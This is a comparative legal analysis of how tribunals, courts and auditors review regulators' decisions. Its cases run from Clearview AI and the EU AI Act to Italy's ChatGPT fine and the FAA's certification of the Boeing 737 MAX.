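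The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules, but Clearview wanted to appeal first. Clearview received permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

The Court of Appeal listed the case for October 19–21, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three disputed questions as Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner, describes them:

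- Does Clearview itself monitor people's behaviour?
- If not, is its work related to monitoring by its clients?
- If so, does the law exclude that work because the clients are foreign states?

Clearview also argued that having to delete the data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). No judgment had been reported by early December. If Clearview loses, the First-tier Tribunal can finally consider the alleged breaches, unless there is a further appeal.

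### The Australian tribunal's faster ruling

Australia's privacy regulator ruled against Clearview in October 2021 and ordered it to stop collecting images of people in Australia and delete those it had. Clearview took the case to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could decide the matter afresh, as its successor later did for Bunnings. Clearview again disputed jurisdiction. It had no office in Australia and had earned no revenue there, according to Bright Law's *When is a foreign company subject to Australian privacy law?*. The tribunal ruled on both jurisdiction and the alleged breaches in a single decision on May 8, 2023, 18 months after Clearview applied.

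The tribunal found that Clearview was carrying on business in Australia. According to Shepparton News, the tribunal reasoned that this remained true as long as the company's software acquired information "from servers in Australia". That test depended on what Clearview did, so the identity of its clients mattered much less than in Britain.

The tribunal agreed with the regulator that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent. In the OAIC's *Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy*, Commissioner Angelene Falk had also called the covert collection "unreasonably intrusive and unfair", but Practical Law's *AAT finds Clearview, AI Inc bound by Privacy Act* reports that the tribunal did not consider the practice unfair. A merits reviewer can accept one finding and reject another in this way only after examining what the company did.

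Lander & Rogers, a law firm, noted that the tribunal left the remedy for a separate hearing. Clearview withdrew in August 2023, before the tribunal made any orders. The OAIC's *Statement on Clearview AI* (2024) explains that the regulator's original order therefore still stands, so the tribunal's different view of fairness had no practical effect. The statement also responded to press reports that Clearview was still collecting Australians' images. Carly Kind, by then the Privacy Commissioner, decided further action was not warranted. The tribunal's faster ruling had settled the law but did not establish whether Clearview was complying with it.

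The British tribunal has not decided whether Clearview can obey such an order. In British Columbia, the company told an appeal court that it could not keep the province's residents out of its database. Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law* reports that the judges rejected this argument, noting that Clearview had restricted data from Illinois after a lawsuit there.

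### The cost of deciding jurisdiction first

The First-tier Tribunal had a sensible reason to begin with jurisdiction. If the Commissioner had no power over Clearview, a long hearing about its database would have wasted time. But the tribunal took 11 months to decide the preliminary issue after a three-day hearing, and the appeals have added three years.

A dispute about jurisdiction is easy to prolong because it usually depends on what a statute means. That is a point of law, the only ground on which the losing side can appeal from the First-tier Tribunal. Each higher court can then interpret the statute for itself, whereas it would normally accept the tribunal's findings of fact. Giving a tribunal full power over the merits does not shorten this part of a case.

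Hearing the merits first does not guarantee a quick result either. In 2020 the Commissioner fined the retailer DSG £500,000 over a cyberattack. Ashfords' *The Security Duty* (2026) describes how the First-tier Tribunal heard the whole case, upheld the finding and halved the fine. The Upper Tribunal then disagreed with it about whether card numbers counted as personal data if the hackers could not identify the cardholders. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal sided with the Commissioner, and the ICO says the case will now return to the First-tier Tribunal. Still, the higher courts in DSG had findings about the attack and the company's security, while in Clearview they have none on the alleged breaches.

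An AI regulator would face the same risk whenever a foreign developer offered a model to British users over the internet. The developer could dispute whether the statute covered it, and a tribunal would not consider the safety evidence until that was settled. Parliament could reduce the risk by defining clearly which foreign developers the law covers. The tribunal could also hear jurisdiction and the merits together, as the Australian tribunal did.

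### Appeals against Ofcom

Companies can challenge many decisions by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, whose members include lawyers, economists and business experts. Under the Communications Act 2003, the tribunal originally decided these appeals on the merits. Parliament changed this in 2017 by adding section 194A to the Act.

The section titled *Disposal of appeals under section 192* requires the tribunal to apply the same principles as a court hearing a judicial review. The tribunal can dismiss the appeal or quash all or part of Ofcom's decision. It can also send the matter back to Ofcom with a direction to decide again, but it can no longer substitute its own decision.

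Ministers argued that merits appeals were slow and expensive and gave large companies too much reason to litigate. Telecoms companies replied that narrowing these appeals would make Ofcom's mistakes harder to correct, especially in complicated economic reasoning. Both arguments have some force, because a company with a lot of money at stake may appeal just to delay a decision, and an expert regulator can get its figures wrong without acting irrationally.

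The change was incomplete, because EU telecoms law still required appeals to take due account of the merits. British judges had accepted that judicial review might have to be more searching than usual to meet that requirement. When Parliament gave Ofcom stronger powers over network security in 2021, it required the tribunal to review security decisions "without taking any special account of the merits of the case", regardless of the older case law derived from the EU.

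The tribunal can still ask whether a security decision was irrational, but it may not scrutinise the decision more closely than an ordinary court would. Parliament has sent these decisions to a specialist tribunal while limiting how far its members can use their expertise. An AI security law could easily copy the rule, because decisions under it would also involve predicting attacks, often from secret evidence.

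### Digital markets and national security

More recent statutes have followed the same approach. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a large technology company "strategic market status" and then set rules for its conduct. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power, a position of strategic significance, and turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. A designated company can challenge its status or the rules only by judicial review, but it can appeal against a fine on the merits.

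The National Security and Investment Act 2021 makes a similar distinction between orders and fines. It requires investors to notify the government of certain deals in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. A company normally has 28 days to seek judicial review of a decision. By March 2025 the government had blocked or unwound five deals, all involving Chinese or Russian investors, according to Hamilton and Padley.

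| Decision | Standard of review |
|---|---|
| The Information Commissioner's fines and enforcement notices | Merits |
| CMA findings that a company broke competition law | Merits |
| Strategic market status and conduct rules | Judicial review |
| Fines under the digital markets and national security investment regimes | Merits |
| Orders blocking a deal on national security grounds | Judicial review |
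| Ofcom decisions covered by section 194A | Judicial review principles |
| Ofcom's listed network security decisions | Judicial review principles, with no special account of the merits |
| CMA merger decisions | Judicial review |

Parliament has tended to allow merits appeals where a regulator punishes a company for something it has done, and only judicial review where the regulator predicts what a company will do or what a deal will lead to. If an AI statute followed this pattern, a developer could ask a tribunal to reconsider a fine for concealing test results, but not a refusal to approve its model, even though the refusal might cost it far more. Hamilton and Padley make a similar point about strategic market status, which a company cannot appeal on the merits even though it may have considerable consequences.

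They suggest that judicial review is attractive to lawmakers who want to respect a regulator's expertise and limit the burden of appeals. They also note that the courts may still review these decisions quite closely. For example, "substantial and entrenched market power" is a new legal concept, so judges will probably have to say what it means.

### The 2026 debate over merger decisions

When the CMA investigates a merger in depth, a panel independent of the officials who opened the case makes the decision. The government has proposed abolishing these panels while keeping judicial review as the only way to challenge the result. Some commentators object that the panels were the reason judicial review was enough, and that without them the tribunal should hear appeals on the merits.

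In *All Change for the UK Merger Regime*, Huijts (2026) considers whether human rights law requires a full merits appeal. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal. Huijts argues that it does not require a full merits appeal in merger cases, because courts treat merger control as a civil matter rather than as something close to a criminal punishment. Courts consider the whole procedure, including the regulator's reasons, the fairness of its process and how closely the tribunal reviews the decision. He concludes that the government may abolish the panels, but that the new system's legitimacy would depend on strong safeguards inside the CMA and sufficiently intensive judicial review.

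Huijts's reasoning answers the legal objection better than the practical one. If officials both investigate a merger and decide on it, and the tribunal checks only legality, nobody independent reconsiders the evidence. An AI regulator that both tested models and ruled on them would have the same weakness. It could leave the final decision to an independent panel, which would provide a second opinion without the delay of a merits appeal.

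### How courts handle scientific uncertainty

The best British evidence on how reviewers handle uncertain science comes from wildlife disputes. *The Scrutiny of Scientific Evidence by UK Courts in Environmental Decisions*, by Caine and Broadbent, compares judicial review with tribunal appeals in cases about protected species and habitats. Wildlife regulators have to predict harm from incomplete evidence, much as an AI regulator would.

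In judicial review, judges normally read written statements and rarely allow cross-examination. They may admit expert evidence to explain technical matters, but not to show that another expert would have decided differently. In a challenge to a licence affecting bats, the judge found that most of the claimant's expert material was of the second kind. The Court of Appeal has accepted that regulators deserve an "enhanced margin of appreciation" in scientific, technical and predictive assessments, so judges should be slower than usual to intervene. In another case, a judge found a minister's reasons about birds unconvincing but not irrational, and so upheld the decision.

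Courts are also unwilling to demand endless research. In a case about Lydd Airport, in Kent, campaigners argued that further studies might have revealed more about the risk to birds. The judge said that the research experts could suggest was "probably limitless" and that the planning inspector was best placed to decide when there was enough. A claimant needs credible evidence of a real rather than hypothetical risk. Someone challenging the approval of an AI model would probably get the same answer if their only argument was that the regulator should have run more tests.

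The regulator does not always win. Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, had said that extra traffic would not significantly harm Ashdown Forest, a protected heath, if it stayed below 1,000 cars a day. A local housing plan then took the increase above that figure, but Natural England still advised that there would be no significant effect. In 2017 Mr Justice Jay held that this advice was irrational. It contradicted Natural England's own threshold, so he did not have to know how much nitrogen dioxide a heath can tolerate. An AI regulator that published a threshold and then ignored it would be open to the same challenge.

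### How tribunals handle it

When the First-tier Tribunal hears appeals against some environmental penalties and orders, it can go much further than a judge in a judicial review. It makes a fresh decision on the evidence, giving appropriate weight to the regulator's view, and can sit with expert members. The parties can question each other's witnesses, so a scientist may have to defend an assumption that a judge in a judicial review would only read about.

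Natural England had limited the number of gamebirds that a commercial shoot in Suffolk could release near a protected heath. In *Warren v Natural England* (2018), the tribunal heard detailed evidence, found the regulator's witnesses unsatisfactory and preferred those of the shoot. It substantially changed the limits, which a court could not have done in a judicial review.

The Upper Tribunal overturned the decision in 2019. The First-tier Tribunal had thought that the habitat regulations did not bind it, but the Upper Tribunal held that a reviewer deciding in the regulator's place must follow the same principles as the regulator. These include the precautionary principle, which calls for protective action even when the evidence of harm is uncertain. The Upper Tribunal also reversed the First-tier Tribunal's ruling that Natural England's employees could not be expert witnesses, holding that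 they could be if they disclosed whom they worked for. The ruling on experts matters for AI because many of the people who understand a test will work for the regulator or the developer.

The Upper Tribunal was more cautious in *Forager Ltd v Natural England*. Natural England had ordered a company to stop harvesting wild sea kale from the beach at Dungeness, and the First-tier Tribunal, a judge sitting with an expert, upheld the order. The Upper Tribunal found the order defective because it did not list the steps the company could take to comply. Natural England asked the Upper Tribunal to add the steps itself to save the cost of another hearing. The judge refused and sent the case back so that a panel with an expert member could hear evidence about what the steps should be.

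## The European Union: AI Act decisions and the test of manifest error

In *Forager*, a British judge refused to settle a technical question without an expert on the panel. The EU sends many such questions to expert boards of appeal, but it did not create one for AI. A developer that disputes a European Commission decision under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, must go to a court of generalist judges. These judges normally correct only clear mistakes in complex technical judgements.

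### Who decides what under the AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) describes the Act's enforcement as a hybrid, in which national authorities supervise AI systems and the Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office.

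*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. The Office is now the only regulator under the AI Act for most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. If another company builds a product on an OpenAI model, a national authority normally supervises that product.

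Companies challenge Commission decisions in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

| Decision | Who makes it | Where a company can challenge it | Depth of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or withdrawing a certificate for a high-risk system | A notified body | An appeal procedure that the Act does not describe | Not stated |
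| Ordering a company to fix or withdraw a risky system | A national authority | National courts | Depends on national law |
| Ruling on whether a national order was justified | The Commission | General Court | Legality |
| Restricting a system that the AI Office supervises | The AI Office | General Court | Legality |
| Requesting the restriction or recall of a general-purpose model | The Commission | General Court | Legality |
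| Fining a company that the Commission or AI Office supervises | The Commission or AI Office | General Court | Unlimited, for the fine |

### Certificates from private assessors

A notified body is an assessor, usually a private company, that a member state has designated to check products before they go on sale. Under the AI Act, notified bodies assess some biometric systems and the AI in products such as medical devices. Developers assess most other high-risk systems themselves, so there is no certificate for an outsider to dispute.

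According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, a notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict an AI system's certificate if the system no longer meets the AI Act's requirements and the developer does not fix the problem in time. The body must give reasons. The article also states that an appeal procedure "shall be available", but does not specify who must provide it, who may use it or how closely the reviewer should examine the decision. A notified body might therefore argue that its own complaints desk satisfies Article 44, even though the desk is not an outside reviewer. By contrast, the EU's 2024 law on the cybersecurity of digital products makes member states responsible for providing an appeal (Springflod, *Article 48 Appeal against decisions of notified bodies*, 2024).

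Article 44 covers appeals about "conformity certificates issued", so it may allow challenges to approvals as well as refusals. A patients' group that distrusted a diagnostic system could argue that the article lets it appeal against the system's certificate, though it might still have to show standing.

The 2026 amendments make the AI Office responsible for these assessments where it supervises the system, but require the Commission to delegate the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The amendments do not specify whether a developer that fails such an assessment should appeal under Article 44 or sue the Commission in the General Court.

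### National orders and the Commission's check on them

A national authority can investigate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the steps. The authority first evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally giving the company no more than 15 working days. If the company fails to do so, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. They then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned use of AI. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified under the Act.

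The absence of objections is weak evidence that the order was right, because the other authorities may never have tested the system. The company can still challenge the order in the national courts.

If another authority objects to the measure, or the Commission thinks it breaks EU law, the Commission consults the company and evaluates the measure. Article 81 of the AI Act gives it six months from the original notification, or 60 days for a banned use. If the Commission upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise, the first state must withdraw its order. The Commission decides whether the measure is "justified", which is a broader question than whether it is lawful, so this check may come closer to merits review than a court case would. But the company cannot start the procedure itself, and the Commission is not a court. A national judge could not overrule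 the Commission's conclusion either, because the Court of Justice held in *Foto-Frost* (1987) that only the EU's own courts may declare an EU decision invalid.

Some national orders will be much easier to review than others. Under Article 83 of the AI Act, an authority can restrict a high-risk system if its provider fails to correct a formal fault, such as missing technical documents. A judge can check whether the documents exist. Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Because such a system breaks no rule, the judge must review the authority's prediction of harm.

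### Powers over general-purpose models

The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or by other means (European Commission's *Article 92*). If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm across the EU, the Commission may request that the developer reduce the risk. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate" (European Commission's *Article 93*).

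The US government also made a request of OpenAI, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but the EU can penalise a developer that refuses. *Article 101* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently failing to comply. A developer would therefore have a good argument that it can challenge a recall request immediately, without first disobeying it and waiting for a fine. *Recital 169*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports this by stating that the EU's courts can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act.

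### Which provisions apply now

The 2026 amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but left most of the enforcement and review procedures on their original timetable. Article 79 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the *Article 79* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an independent website about the Act. The Commission's powers to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers took effect the same day.

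The requirements for high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Before the first date, a national authority cannot order a company to withdraw a recruitment tool for failing to meet them. Many older systems will remain exempt after these dates, because the requirements generally cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly.

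Authorities can already act against banned uses. Since December 2, 2026, the bans have covered systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This can include an image generator designed for other purposes if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably. The Act does not set a maximum failure rate, so the regulator will have to decide how reliable the safeguards must be, and a court may have to decide whether that decision was lawful.

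### Why fines get a fuller review than restrictions

The EU's treaties let its courts review the legality of decisions, so a court may annul an unlawful restriction but cannot replace it with a better one. The treaties make an exception for penalties, over which legislation may give the courts "unlimited jurisdiction". The AI Act uses this exception, so the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Lawmakers probably could not have given the courts the same power over a recall, because a recall is not a penalty. British law often draws a similar distinction between punishing past conduct and predicting future harm.

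Suppose the Commission fined a developer €100 million and ordered it to withdraw a model. The General Court could cut the fine to €40 million, but it could not replace the withdrawal with an order to install a filter. The court's unlimited power covers only the penalty itself. It would review only the legality of the finding that the developer broke the Act, so it might give some deference to any complex technical judgement behind that finding.

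### How a manifest error case works

The EU courts often study the evidence closely before deciding whether a regulator has made a "manifest error of assessment", although the phrase seems to mean a mistake that anyone could see. They developed this approach in disputes about a microscope, an antibiotic and a merger.

The Technical University of Munich had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. The Commission consulted a group of experts, concluded that a European company did make one, and refused the exemption. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice held that procedural protections matter even more when a regulator has discretion over a complex technical question. The regulator must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially,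 hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons.

The Commission had failed on every point. Nothing showed that its experts understood the scientific fields in which the university would use the microscope, the university had no chance to put its case to them, and the Commission gave inadequate reasons. The Court could therefore strike down the decision without comparing the microscopes itself. The Court had required the kind of procedure that Judge Bazelon wanted for decisions about nuclear waste, which American courts lost the power to add in *Vermont Yankee*.

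*Pfizer Animal Health* (2002) concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave animals to speed their growth. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned this use in 1998 because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld the ban. It held that a regulator may act before the science is settled, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. A regulator may also reject its experts' conclusion if it gives reasons backed by evidence of comparable scientific quality. The court checked whether the Council had a scientific basis for its fear, but left the Council to decide how much risk was acceptable.

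*Tetra Laval* (2005) concerned a merger that the Commission had blocked on the basis of a prediction. Tetra Laval, which dominated the market for drinks cartons, wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission expected Tetra to use its strength in cartons to win customers for Sidel's machines. The lower court annulled the decision, partly because the Commission had poorly supported its forecast of growth in plastic bottles and had refused to consider Tetra's promises about its future behaviour. The Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had replaced its assessment with their own.

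The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal and explained what judges must check, even where a regulator has discretion over complex economic questions:

- Is the evidence accurate, reliable and consistent?
- Does it include all the information needed to assess the situation?
- Can it support the conclusion that the regulator drew from it?

The Court held that evidence is especially important when a regulator makes a prediction, because the regulator has to show a likely chain of cause and effect that has not happened yet. These checks resemble the American ones in *State Farm*. As in *Baltimore Gas*, the judges still do not choose between two conclusions the evidence could support.

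EU courts still defer to regulators on science. In a November 2025 judgment, reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, the General Court recognised the "broad discretion" of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in complex technical assessments. The court cited *Bilbaína de Alquitranes* (2017), a case that the Commission lost. The Commission had classified a coal tar pitch as toxic to aquatic life by adding up the toxicity of its ingredients, without considering that the pitch barely dissolves. The Court of Justice upheld the ruling that this was a manifest error. The judges could reach that conclusion without working out how toxic the pitch was, because the Commission had ignored a fact that could change the answer.

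An AI developer could use the same approach. If the AI Office recalled a model because a jailbreak worked in 30 of 100 attempts, the court could ask whether the testers used the version on sale, whether they switched on its usual safeguards, and whether the Office considered the developer's own results. It could also ask why the Office concluded from 30 successful attempts that the model posed a serious risk to the EU. If the Office had good answers, the court would not decide whether it would have ordered the recall itself.

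### The expert board in the triclosan case

Several EU agencies have boards of appeal that can look further into technical questions. *Administrative Precedent and the Application of the REACH Regulation* (Fasey and Bolzonello, 2019) describes ECHA's board as an independent part of the agency with three members. It must include at least one lawyer and one technical expert. A company that loses before the board can go to the General Court.

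In *BASF Grenzach v ECHA*, the General Court (2019) explained how the board's review differs from a court's. BASF Grenzach made triclosan, an antibacterial used in some cosmetics. Regulators suspected that triclosan persisted in the environment and might disrupt hormones. In 2014 ECHA asked the company for a test of how it breaks down in fresh water and sea water, a study of its effects on rats' nervous systems, and a study of sexual development in fish. ECHA also asked for existing data on the heart and circulation.

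BASF appealed to the board, arguing, among other things, that sewage plants removed most of the triclosan from waste water. The board replied that the plants did not remove all of it. Triclosan seemed to be widespread in some rivers and lakes, and concentrations in the sea remained relatively high. At the hearing, ECHA produced three studies to answer BASF's expert. In 2016 the board cancelled the request for heart data and upheld the rest.

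BASF then complained to the General Court that the board had looked only for manifest errors, when it should have assessed triclosan afresh using the latest science. The court distinguished how much of the decision the board must reconsider from how closely it must examine the parts in dispute.

The court ruled against BASF on how much the board must reconsider. The board examines the appellant's arguments and does not have to repeat the whole evaluation. The appellant must show an error in the scientific assessment, not merely that another result would have been better. The court based this on the board's rules, which limit late arguments and evidence, and on how ECHA makes these requests. Scientists from the member states take part, and if any state or ECHA proposes changes, a committee of member states must agree unanimously before ECHA can adopt the decision. If the board had to follow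 the same steps, it could not rule without the committee's consent.

The court held that the manifest error test does not apply to the board. EU judges use that test when they review highly complex scientific facts, but lawmakers required the board to include people with scientific training so that it could assess such facts itself. The board must therefore decide whether the company has shown any error, obvious or not.

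In a related case about a rubber additive, Germany argued that the board should not examine the science at all. ECHA's *For the first time, the General Court rules on decisions* reports that the court also rejected this argument. If the board finds an error, it can make the decision itself or send it back, but must first take account of the member states' role in the original decision.

The board's review lies between merits review and legality review. It looks closely at disputed science without starting again. The EU trade mark office's boards go further and re-examine the whole case, because their rules are different. The board of ACER, the energy regulators' agency, did too little when it reviewed a refusal to exempt Aquind, a planned electricity cable between Britain and France. It checked only for manifest errors. The General Court annulled the board's decision in 2020, and the Court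 of Justice agreed in 2023 that an expert board cannot limit its review in this way.

### The missing board for AI

The AI Act has no equivalent. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency with its own board. The Act creates a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. Under the panel's rules on EUR-Lex, its role is to support enforcement. It can help the AI Office assess a model, but a developer cannot appeal to it. Panel members who had helped build the case for a recall would also be poorly placed to review it.

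As a result, a chemical company that has to run a test on fish can get a closer scientific review than an AI company that has to withdraw its main product. The General Court may commission an expert report, but its judges would still review the regulator's complex assessments only for manifest errors.

A board for AI would need different rules on timing. BASF's appeal automatically suspended ECHA's request, and the board took two years to decide. The General Court's president then refused to suspend the tests during the court case because BASF had not shown urgency. The final ruling came five years after ECHA's request. A two-year automatic suspension would make recalling a dangerous AI model almost pointless. Lawmakers could keep a recall in force during the appeal and give the board a deadline of a few weeks.

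### Italy's restriction of ChatGPT

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, used the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to restrict ChatGPT before the AI Act existed. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the case to press reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT on March 20, 2023. On March 30, the Garante issued an urgent temporary ban on processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. On April 11, the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI then made its privacy policy more visible and offered a form for refusing the use of personal data in training.

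In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It accused the company of failing to report the March 2023 data breach, identify a legal basis for training its models, inform people properly and check users' ages. OpenAI challenged the decision in Rome's civil court on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount.

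The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, on the first ground alone. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU normally answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main European office. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that the Garante had begun the case lawfully but should then have transferred it to Ireland.

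The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 15, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. Colla found no legal basis for this distinction, which would also force a court to examine the alleged violations before deciding which regulator could investigate them. The GDPR does not expressly cover a company that gains a main European office during a case, so she relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. According to that opinion, a case can move to another authority until a final decision has been made. She acknowledged that the opinion was not a primary source of EU law but treated it as authoritative guidance.

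She did not defer to the Garante on whether it had the power to act. But as with Clearview in Britain, a dispute over that power left the alleged violations undecided. The court also did not need to consider OpenAI's alternative request for a smaller fine. The full reasons, which became available in May, show that the court did not overturn the "substance" of the Garante's decision, contrary to what Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported the day after the ruling. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

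The court did not review the 2023 ban, although the ban had affected users far more directly than the fine. OpenAI had negotiated an end to the ban, much as Anthropic did with the US export order. Colla noted that the GDPR still lets any national authority take urgent provisional measures to protect people, even when another country's regulator leads. An emergency ban could therefore be lawful even where a later fine would not be.

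The AI Act could produce similar disputes. An Italian authority would probably lack the power to ban ChatGPT under the Act, because the AI Office now supervises ChatGPT, but the Garante keeps its separate powers under the GDPR. A company could also change regulators under the Act by merging with the developer of the model it uses. Article 75, which defines the AI Office's exclusive powers, does not specify what would happen to an unfinished national case. Lawmakers could prevent another ruling like the one in Rome by stating whether the national authority should finish the case or hand it over.

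## Auditors who cannot overturn a decision: the Boeing 737 MAX and New York's hiring-algorithm law

The judge in Rome cancelled OpenAI's fine without deciding whether ChatGPT had broken the law, because she first had to settle which regulator could bring the case. A public auditor can examine how a regulator did its work without settling that question or waiting for anyone to sue. However, auditors cannot cancel a decision, and officials may reject their advice. Official reviews of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and of New York City's law on hiring algorithms found mistakes that a court would probably have missed, but the regulators have been slow to act on some of the advice and have refused to follow the rest.

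### What auditors may do

Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) examines public spending for Parliament. Under the National Audit Act 1983, it can investigate how economically, efficiently and effectively a department has used its resources, and it has a right to see the documents it reasonably needs. It reports to the House of Commons, where the Public Accounts Committee often questions the officials responsible.

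Most large US departments have an inspector general, who audits the department from within and reports to both its head and Congress. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, inspectors general can read the department's records, interview its staff and subpoena documents from companies. The head of a department normally cannot stop an audit. The defence secretary can stop one to protect national security, but must then tell Congress. Inspectors general have less job security than judges. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them at once.

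Auditors can also hire specialists, repeat a regulator's checks and publish what they find. The regulator replies to each of their recommendations. If it rejects one, they can only hope that publicity or the legislature will change its mind.

### Policy and performance

The 1983 Act does not let the NAO question the merits of a department's policy objectives. Suppose ministers decided that no AI model on sale should give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The NAO would have to accept that aim, but it could ask whether the government's tests measured this kind of help, whether officials tested the version that went on sale, and whether they followed their own rules.

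The threshold is harder to classify. If Parliament wrote a figure into the statute, auditors would probably have to treat it as policy. If officials chose the figure to achieve the ministers' aim, auditors could ask what evidence the officials had for it and whether it served that aim. Auditors would have a weaker case if they wanted a stricter figure only because they thought the public should bear less risk.

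### A threshold that depends on a forecast

Aviation has unusually clear numerical thresholds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, requires a failure to be less likely the more harm it could do. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a proposed rule, describes guidance that many manufacturers use:

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate |
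|---|---|
| Catastrophic: could destroy the aircraft | 1 per billion flight hours |
| Hazardous: greatly reduces the ability of the aircraft or crew to cope | 1 per 10 million flight hours |
| Major: reduces that ability to a lesser extent | 1 per 100,000 flight hours |

The manufacturer has to forecast how serious a failure would be, then show that it would be rare enough. If engineers mistakenly classify a catastrophic failure as hazardous, they could allow a failure rate 100 times too high. An auditor could therefore accept all three figures as policy and still find that the regulator had applied the wrong one. Investigators found a mistake of this kind in the certification of the 737 MAX.

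### What the FAA approved

In March 2017 the FAA approved the first version of the 737 MAX as a change to an existing aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that some of the design rules the MAX had to meet dated from 1967, when the FAA certified the original 737. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to reassess the parts of an aircraft it changes and any parts those changes affect, but not the rest.

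The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would still handle as the rules required. MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by up to 0.55 degrees, and only at high altitude. During certification, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to relatively low altitudes and speeds, where pilots have less room to recover. A false reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, could trigger MCAS repeatedly. According to the FAA, investigators found that Boeing's safety assessments had considered one activation but not several in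 a row, and that Boeing should have classed an MCAS failure as catastrophic.

The classification depended partly on how quickly a pilot would react. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* describes a revised 2016 assessment in which Boeing concluded that a failure would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond. Boeing assumed pilots would respond within four seconds and did not give the assessment to the FAA.

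### What Boeing did on the FAA's behalf

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to employees of the manufacturer. The Boeing employees who did this work represented the FAA but were still paid by Boeing. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that there were about 1,500 of them, while the FAA office that supervised them had a staff of 47, including 25 engineers and technical project managers.

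Boeing divided the MAX project into certification plans, each covering part of the work. By late 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 plans. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them, according to The Columbian. The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it handed final approval of the system back to Boeing, Insurance Journal (2020) reports.

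The FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment and recommended delegating it did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. The FAA official who agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the flight manual did not know either. The FAA's test pilots knew because they had flown the aircraft in the summer of 2016, but they did not tell the agency's engineers.

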